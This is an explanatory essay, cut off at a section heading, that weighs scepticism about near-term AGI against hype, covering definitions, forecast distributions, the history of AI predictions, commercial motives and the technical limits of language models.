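# Scepticism about near-term AGI: sound reasoning or reaction against hype?

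## What is meant by AGI, timelines, hype and scepticism

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do at least nearly all the cognitive work that people can. Researchers, company heads and commentators disagree by decades about when it will come. Those who doubt that it is near are usually called sceptics. Some of their critics say this doubt is mostly a reaction to exaggerated claims by AI companies and has little to do with evidence about AI.

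Even people who have led large AI laboratories disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In February 2026 Andrew Ng, the founding lead of the research group Google Brain, said that an AI matching human intelligence is "many decades away" (PYMNTS, *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, 2026). In October Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). They mean roughly the same thing by AGI. Ng defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis, and Hassabis defines it as AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Their disagreement is therefore probably about AI itself, whereas many other disputes over dates depend much more on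 how AGI is defined.

### Definitions of AGI and HLMI

AGI has no agreed definition or test. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scienceline (2026) that none of the tests experts have proposed is satisfactory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), collects eight definitions, which vary widely in how much they require. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work". "Top-expert-dominating AI" has to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, and has to bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One group of researchers scores AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%.

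If the bar is set low enough, AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has said it is, but R&D World noted that he was counting an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced the arrival of AGI in 2023 because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while conceding that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that the term had become marketing. Because definitions of AGI differ so much, Huang's "already" and Ng's "many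 decades" could both be true.

Surveys of researchers mostly use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the wording of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility and not adoption. This is a higher bar than AGI in the sense above. It covers physical work as well as cognitive work, and it requires machines to be both better and cheaper. A forecaster should therefore date HLMI no earlier than AGI. (An older survey used the same label for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a good deal easier.)

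The choice of definition may move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues also asked about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This seems almost the same event as HLMI, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The two sets of questions differed in some other ways, but if both describe one event, wording alone explains most of the 69-year gap.

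Definitions matter for short-term forecasts too. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast two milestones in one post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters expect that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team, will probably arrive during 2027. They give odds of between 35% and 65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. A newspaper could report either as the group's AGI forecast.

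### What AI systems can do in December 2026

Many of the claims in this debate are a year or more old, and AI systems have changed since. A common measure of their ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a system completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 the research organisation METR put the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for software tasks at 80% success. The best figure a few weeks earlier was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI systems also found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software during 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann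 hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Also in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues add that METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. However, Ben Goertzel, one of the people who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only did faster what Goertzel could do alone. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn what it knows.

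### Timelines as probability distributions

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives. F(t) is the probability that it has arrived by date t. F rises with t but may level off below 1, since a person can think that AGI might never come. The median is the date at which F reaches one half. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on F, fitted a smooth curve to those points, and averaged all the respondents' curves to get a combined forecast.

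A single date leaves most of this out. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis stood by an earlier forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, which is one point on F. His October forecast of "two to three years" has no probability attached. He moved by a year or two if that is a median, but much further if it is a date by which he is nearly sure.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, and its 2026 results show what else a headline date can leave out. Its definition is unusually exact. AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system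 exists. *If* that happens, the median expert put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The headline date was 2050. But 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4, so the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40%, and the true median falls some years later. (This is rough, because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, show why the shape matters as much as the median.

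| AGI arrives in | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 4% | 30% |
| 2032–2036 | 16% | 12% |
| 2037–2041 | 30% | 8% |
| 2042–2056 | 40% | 15% |
| 2057 or later, or never | 10% | 35% |

Ana and Ben both reach 50% at the end of 2041, so they have the same median. Ana expects slow, steady progress. Ben thinks that present methods may well reach AGI within a few years, and that if they fail, the field will need a new idea. Their probabilities for the next five years differ by a factor of more than seven, which is a large disagreement for anyone with a decision to make before 2031. Ben is more sceptical than Ana about the long run.

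If 2031 ends without AGI and neither Ana nor Ben has learned anything else, Ana's median barely moves, to late 2042 (spreading each row evenly over its years). Ben has to drop the 30% assigned to the first five years, which leaves 70%. Half of that is 35%, the total of the next three rows, so Ben's median moves back fifteen years to the end of 2056, even though Ben's view of how AI works has not changed.

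Ben's case also shows how the most likely date can differ from the median. Ben's most likely five-year period is the next five years, a decade before the median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had confused the two measures by comparing the group's earlier most likely date with later medians.

### Three claims a sceptic may deny

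A "sceptic" may deny that AGI will come soon, that present methods lead to it, or that it would quickly transform society, and may hold any of these views without the others.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of present methods. Early in 2025 LeCun said that making large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) ever bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). This was a claim about method rather than timing. A year later LeCun was calling expectations of AGI overblown, but Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026) puts the wait at years, whereas Ng expects many decades. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end can still expect AGI soon if they expect a better method soon, while a believer in present methods may expect to wait twenty years for the chips and data.

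People who look at the same test results can still forecast different dates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a wait of several decades. They have a crucial disagreement about how much progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) reveals about progress towards HLMI, so a run of high scores will change Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's.

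The claim about society is also separate. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use in products and from measurable effects on work, productivity or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The philosopher Dan Williams, who leans towards scepticism, thinks the best sceptical arguments are all of this kind, in that they concern how fast and how far AI will go and don't dispute the direction.

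### Confident scepticism and uncertainty

Someone who doubts that AGI will come within ten years might give it a probability of 40% or of 1%. Confident scepticism means assigning a very low probability to near-term AGI, where near-term means within about ten years. Ng seems to hold this view when he speaks of "many decades", as do the sceptics in Scienceline who speak of decades or even centuries. The same article also quotes the philosopher Raphaël Millière, whose position is different because he holds only that the course of AI is difficult to predict.

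It also needs different support. If AI is hard to predict, forecasters should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, which counts against 1% as well as 99%. Justifying 1% takes something more, such as an argument that a necessary ingredient is missing and cannot arrive in time, or a low starting probability that the evidence has failed to raise. Williams knows of no decisive sceptical argument, and accepts that sceptics must therefore allow that the people they doubt may be right. At Davos in January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was confident in the other direction. He said that AI at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields could take a few years, and that it was "very hard" to see how it could take longer. That leaves almost no probability for later dates, so it needs an argument just as Ng's claim does.

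### Hype, and the reasons and causes of a belief

The word "hype" is used nearly as loosely as "AGI". The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found that some writers use it for a general state of excitement about AI, and others for any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support. A narrower sense is more useful in the dispute over timelines, where hype means claims about a technology that are stronger than the evidence for them and that serve to win money, attention or support. Hype in this sense can turn out to be true, as it would if a company promised AGI in three years without evidence and AGI then arrived in three years.

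Reacting against hype means lowering one's estimate of the chance of AGI because the claims are loud, exaggerated or made by people one dislikes, rather than because of evidence about AI. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance within ten years and then hears a chief executive promise it by Christmas. A reader who thinks the promise is worthless and stays at 20% has simply ignored it, while one who drops to 10% out of annoyance has reacted against hype.

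It is hard for an observer to tell sound scepticism from a reaction against hype, because people who expect AGI to take a long time often complain about hype too. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was at least a decade away and that many companies were exaggerating what their AI agents could do, as Fortune (2025) reported. These statements alone don't show whether he tested the agents, found them weak and drew both conclusions from that, or whether irritation with the exaggeration led him to give a later date for AGI.

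The stories differ because a person's reasons for a belief are distinct from its causes. The reasons are what the person takes as evidence that the belief is true. The causes are whatever led the person to hold it, and these can include a salary, a circle of friends or a dislike of sales pitches. Sometimes a reason is also a cause, as when a researcher watches a system fail at a simple task and concludes that AGI is far off. Often they differ. A professor may sincerely cite the inability of AI systems to learn from experience, though the doubt began with irritation at a keynote speech. An engineer at an AI company may expect AGI in three years because colleagues do, while sincerely citing trend lines.

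Philosophers call an explanation of why someone holds a belief *debunking* if it would apply equally were the belief false. Examples include saying that someone predicts AGI in three years because the value of her shares depends on it, or that someone predicts it in fifty because he cannot stand the people who predict three.

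## Failed promises and commercial motives as reasons for doubt

People who doubt that AGI is near often argue that AI researchers promised human-level machines long ago and were wrong, and that today's promises come largely from companies that need investors' money. Both claims are mostly true, but it is far less clear how much either should change a forecast.

### What the founders promised

Artificial intelligence got its name from a 1955 funding proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where ten people would spend two months working out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014)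 judged the proposal by what its writers could have known at the time. They concluded that it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, because some of the four had built working computers or programming languages and their plan broke the problem into sensible parts. Yet every task on the list was far harder than the proposers thought.

Bolder forecasts followed, some with dates. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, and the mathematician I. J. Good made the most specific ones. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the original texts of these and other early predictions.

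| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is the world chess champion | 1967 | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines are capable of any work that a man can do | 1980 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1962 | A machine with a baby's intelligence learns enough to design a better machine, and science advances explosively | 1978 | Did not happen |
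| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Still unsolved at the end of the century |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | 1984–2004 | Did not happen |

The way these forecasts failed matters more than the number of failures. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. Computers could already do calculations that only very gifted people could do, so understanding an ordinary sentence seemed a small further step, but it was a huge one. Researchers now speak of Moravec's paradox, the finding that high-level reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement, which people find easy, take enormous amounts. A sceptic can fairly ask whether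 someone who sees AGI coming because Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis is repeating the early researchers' mistake about chess.

Later forecasters did not obviously do better. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 predictions of the date of human-level AI, made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's: excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviations were 26 and 27 years. The predictions that had already failed also looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. An expert who says "about twenty years" may therefore be relying more on habit than on knowledge.

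### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser agrees that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate how much there was. For example, he doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI in his 1960 forecast, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and in some kinds of service and problem-solving. This only partly excuses the forecast, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do. Simon said that machines would be technically capable of all of this work by 1980, and they were not.

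The most extreme forecast of the period may well have been invented. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and greatly exaggerated the abilities of the Stanford robot Shakey, which could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system was between 4 and 400 years away, but the earliest such statement Muehlhauser could find from either man dates from 1977, after the mood had changed.

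A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. Of the respondents, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected it to take longer than the 20 years Simon had allowed. A majority still gave dates that had passed by 2022, so the field leaned towards optimism, though much less than its most quotable members did.

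After that the forecasts nearly stopped. The collection that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computer power. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" and later co-founded DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". A small group promised AGI in twenty years until about 1973, and most of the field then avoided the subject for decades, so the common picture of researchers making that promise for seventy years is wrong.

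This also weakens the finding about 15 to 25 years. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Different searchers might have found different predictions. And anyone who said in 2012 that AGI was 15 to 25 years away predicted it for between 2027 and 2037, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

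### Dreyfus and the AI winters

The early optimists had one serious critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a cycle of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of the day would fade in the same way. He argued that people use context to resolve ambiguity in language and recognise objects through processes they are unaware of, and that the programs of the time, which followed hand-written rules, could do neither. Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser expected a poor argument but reached nearly the same verdict, adding that AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did.

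Dreyfus then went too far. He suggested that computers might be near the boundary of their abilities, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent ones, which in the long run would require "non-digital automata". Digital computers went on to beat every human at chess and to translate between languages well enough to be useful. Dreyfus had found real faults in one way of programming computers and drawn a conclusion about digital computers in general. (Other critics did worse. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, rules out intelligent machines. Muehlhauser could not find any explanation in Taube's book of why the same theorem doesn't rule out intelligent brains.)

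Funders lost patience for simpler reasons. In 1966 an American advisory committee, ALPAC, found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes a pattern in which researchers promised more than their technology could do, and funders became disillusioned and withdrew their money. The periods of reduced funding that followed are known as AI winters.

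The severity of the 1970s AI winter is disputed. The historian Thomas Haigh points out that membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, and his *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the field grew steadily through the decade. By this account, the real winter came after the boom of the 1980s, when companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that copied the decisions of specialists in one narrow field. Some of these worked. R1, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Then the bubble burst, and Haigh writes in Communications of the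 ACM that the slump that followed lasted two decades.

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about useful narrow products, so this crash should not count as another failed promise of AGI. Senior researchers warned against the excitement at the time, and in 1984, near the peak of the boom, they introduced the term "AI winter" for what they wanted to avoid. The 1980s show that companies oversell AI and that investors lose money when they do. But the historical evidence about dates for AGI comes mostly from one episode, in which a few people who knew each other and used similar methods made the same mistake.

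### Who gains from the claims

Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use in 1955, because McCarthy and the other applicants for funding needed a label that would tie together unrelated problems, appeal to the funder and distinguish them from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Truthout's *AI Hype Is the Product and Everyone’s Buying It* adds that early researchers won Cold War defence money with huge claims and little evidence, and compares them with today's companies, which mainly chase market valuations.

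AGI now attracts a lot more money than it used to. MIT Technology Review argued in 2025 that the expectation of AGI supports the share prices of some of the world's most valuable companies and justifies their spending on data centres and power plants. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings by October 2026. Such companies gain if investors believe that AGI is close, whether or not it is.

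The industry may also gain from warnings. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines "criti-hype" as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". The term is associated with Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, whose essay on criticism and technology hype was the subject of Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Accusations of criti-hype became common in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of disaster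 bring press coverage and impress investors. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper on the public backlash, argues that fear of AI also helps the companies politically, by diverting attention from the harm AI is already doing and giving them more influence over how it is regulated.

Coxon had insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio's reply is the most careful version of the criti-hype argument because it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, since a technology that might wipe out civilisation also sounds capable of routine tasks such as answering work emails.

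This is plausible, but there is little evidence that warnings sell AI. Seymour's article observes that talk of extinction hasn't hurt business, but that doesn't show that it helps. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and names empowerment and efficiency among their themes, so if danger sells AI, it probably sells it to investors rather than households. The commercial motive also can't explain where the idea came from. Turing said in a 1951 radio broadcast that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Good was writing about an intelligence explosion in 1959, long before there were AI companies to invest in. The motive doesn't fit everyone who repeats the warning today, either. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

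Some of the best-known critics of hype make no claim about when AGI will arrive. *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), by Green with Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang, examines what hype does for the AI industry and explicitly sets aside whether the claims are scientifically valid. It argues that hype matters because it helps the industry gather power and resources, spreads AI rapidly through one sector after another, and leaves the public with little say. The paper therefore rejects teaching people how AI works as a remedy, and recommends undermining the legitimacy of those who spread the hype and organising against them. This argument about power would be just as good if AGI arrived in 2028, and perhaps more urgent, so a sceptic can't cite it in support of a late date.

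In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball similarly argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose work is beyond the rest of us. In his view, journalists then assume that the people who build the technology must know best. He says the real counter-argument concerns this framing, not the numbers or probabilities. His complaint about journalists is fair, and Armstrong and colleagues' data support it, since the experts' dates were no less scattered than those of outsiders. But a reader who wants to know when AGI will come still needs a probability, and Ball does not offer one.

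Bender's argument comes closer to the technical question. Programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate text are separate systems built for different purposes, and Bender thinks that giving them all a single name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. If so, asking when "it" will become general makes little sense. The argument fits chess and protein programs well but is less convincing for the large language models of 2026, which translate, write software and work on mathematical proofs within a single system.

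Some critics of the industry also think that talk of hype misses the point. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer call it "dangerously inadequate", partly because they see a jobs crisis caused by AI already unfolding. One can distrust AI companies completely and still think that their products are powerful. A company's motive to exaggerate, or its chief executive's poor record, is a reason to give its forecasts little weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

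### From "hyped" to "far off"

Even if a sceptic shows that AGI is heavily overhyped, they need some reason to think that overhyped technologies usually arrive late or not at all before they can conclude that AGI is far off.

The best-known account of how hype relates to technology is the research firm Gartner's hype cycle, in which a new technology sets off a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs slowly to widespread use. Little evidence supports this pattern. The technology writer David Gerard notes that it is not based on empirical studies and leaves out technologies that take another path. In 2024 The Economist, quoted in doc.surf's *Gartner hype cycle*, traced breakthrough technologies over time and found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence. Many came into wide use without such a rise and fall, and six in ten of those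 that fell into the trough never recovered.

On these figures, roughly half of all technologies enter the trough, since four in ten of those that enter it recover and these recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). Most technologies that enter the trough don't recover, which weakens the view that a slump in AI would merely be a stage on the way to success. The figures also give confident sceptics little support, because they measure whether people adopt a technology, not how long it takes to invent. AI itself fell into a trough after the expert systems and came back with different methods.

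MIT Technology Review compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory that survives every failed deadline. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed its admirers in 2025, they postponed their predicted dates and went on believing. But a forecaster should postpone the date after a disappointment, as the invented forecaster Ben did when 2031 ended without AGI. Good did something similar. In 1962 he expected the breakthrough in 16 years, and by 1970 he thought it was about 24 years away. The comparison would be fair for someone who keeps postponing the date by a year or two without becoming less sure that AGI is coming soon.

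### Failed denials and the choice of reference class

Believers in near-term AGI have embarrassing historical examples to cite too, in which experts declared something impossible or remote shortly before it happened. Two of these come up constantly, and the usual retelling of each differs a little from the original.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later a reactor in Chicago sustained a nuclear chain reaction. But according to The Times, Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and said that one could not expect to obtain energy "in this way". He was right about that method, but the reactor used neutrons. Like Dreyfus, he knew the faults of the existing method well and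 mistakenly spoke as if there would be no other.

After a discouraging season of glider trials in 1901, Wilbur Wright reportedly told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. The source is a speech Wright gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he recalled the prediction and joked that he had distrusted himself as a prophet ever since. If he remembered it correctly after seven years, even the person closest to success can misjudge how long it will take by a factor of twenty-five.

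These stories show that a confident denial from an expert is not enough to justify a probability of 1%, but not that such denials are usually wrong. People remember Rutherford because he was wrong, and nobody collects quotations from physicists who correctly said in 1933 that some other device would not work. The same is true of Simon and Minsky, and of Jones's list of failed promises by technology executives, such as Bill Gates's assurance in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. A fair comparison would need a complete record of old forecasts and their outcomes. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such records and found it hard to learn much from them because many long-range forecasts are too vague to score.

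Both sides choose a reference class, the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability for a new one. That probability is low if AGI belongs with the promises of early AI researchers, and high if it belongs with things that eminent people dismissed just before they happened. Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters who reason this way rarely justify their grouping beyond saying that the cases look similar.

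Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If it has failed to happen in *n* tries, and we start out knowing nothing about how likely it is, the chance that it will fail to happen in the next *m* tries is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). Applied to AGI, the rule gives very different answers depending on what counts as a try, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

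| What counts as one try | Tries so far | Tries in the next ten years | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A year since neural networks took over the field, around 2012 | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| A seventieth of all the research effort up to now | 70 | 70, if the next decade's effort equals all past effort | 50% |

None of these is a serious forecast, because the only fact about AI the rule uses is that AGI has not arrived. But each row uses the same history, and someone could reasonably defend any of them. The confident sceptic's 1% is well below all three, so it needs support beyond the record of failure.

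Armstrong and colleagues offer one principled way to choose a reference class. They distinguish achievements that need "grind", meaning hard work and resources applied to a problem that people know how to solve, from those that need insight. Grind is fairly predictable, so counting effort makes sense if AGI mainly needs more chips, data and engineering. If AGI depends on insight, which is harder to predict, extra effort may bring it little closer. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an achievement that nobody could date. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether present methods lack an essential idea before they choose a reference class, and to do that they have to examine the AI systems themselves.

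## The argument from the limits of present AI methods

Sceptics argue on technical grounds that large language models lack abilities that general intelligence needs, and that more chips and data won't supply them. They object to almost every part of how these models are built. Developers first train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. In this second stage, "reasoning models" learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The developer then freezes the network's internal settings, called weights, and releases it.

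### Generalising beyond the training data

The oldest objection comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that neural networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators. They learn something like a curve that fits their training examples, which can be accurate between the examples and badly wrong beyond them. If language models work this way, they should fail abruptly on simple problems that don't resemble their training data. Training on more data should widen the range of problems they can solve, but they should still fail outside that range.

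Marcus used to publish lists of questions that the GPT models of the day got wrong. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later versions soon answered most of them correctly. Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Retesting models on the old questions can't settle this disagreement, because the newer models may have trained on text that discusses those questions.

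The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to get around that difficulty. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) treats generalising from a few examples on novel tasks as a core aspect of intelligence, so each task has a rule that the test-taker must work out afresh. Language models scored 0% on the first version in 2020 and 5% in 2024, before OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% that December using a great deal of computing power. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to novel tasks that GPT models had never shown before (quoted in Willison, 2024). The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version, which was harder.

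In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets a small game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes cases where a model mistook an unfamiliar game for one it knew from training, much like the failures Marcus would predict. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own written notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next.

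This is strong evidence against the view that systems built on language models cannot handle unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence about work in general. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. Melanie Mitchell worries that a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In a 2025 study of similar puzzles, Mitchell and colleagues found that models matching human accuracy often relied on surface features rather than the intended abstraction. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that benchmark scores, and even correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, are not the real-world flexibility that AGI requires. The distinction is fair, but ARC-AGI-3 came closer to testing flexibility than earlier benchmarks did. Their objection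 would be easier to assess if they proposed a new test that they expected the next models to fail.

### Learning from experience and from few examples

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models are a dead end. In his view, they imitate what people have written and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. A model used in an office for six months has the same weights on the last day as on the first. It can consult notes, but it doesn't improve with practice as an employee would. If Sutton is right, AI agents should do well on tasks that someone can specify in full and disappoint in jobs that take months to learn.

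Astra's results show that a model can learn a lot without changing its weights. It worked out each game as it played, and invented a shorthand for recording the positions of objects and the order of its planned moves. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% also shows how much depends on what the model can carry forward. But a game takes far less time to learn than a profession, so these results give little evidence about whether notes can replace a year of practice.

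People also seem to need far fewer examples than machines. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It had about 500 members of the public play the ARC-AGI-3 games and counted their actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

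A sceptic can reply that Astra had first trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, which was Joscha Bach's complaint. That complaint concerns how much data it takes to produce a model, not how much the finished model needs to learn something new. The need for so much training data matters most for skills that leave few records, such as psychotherapy or private negotiation. If a finished model can learn those skills from a handful of cases, inefficient training is mainly a matter of cost. Whether it can is still unclear, because the best evidence so far comes from small games.

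### Models of the physical world

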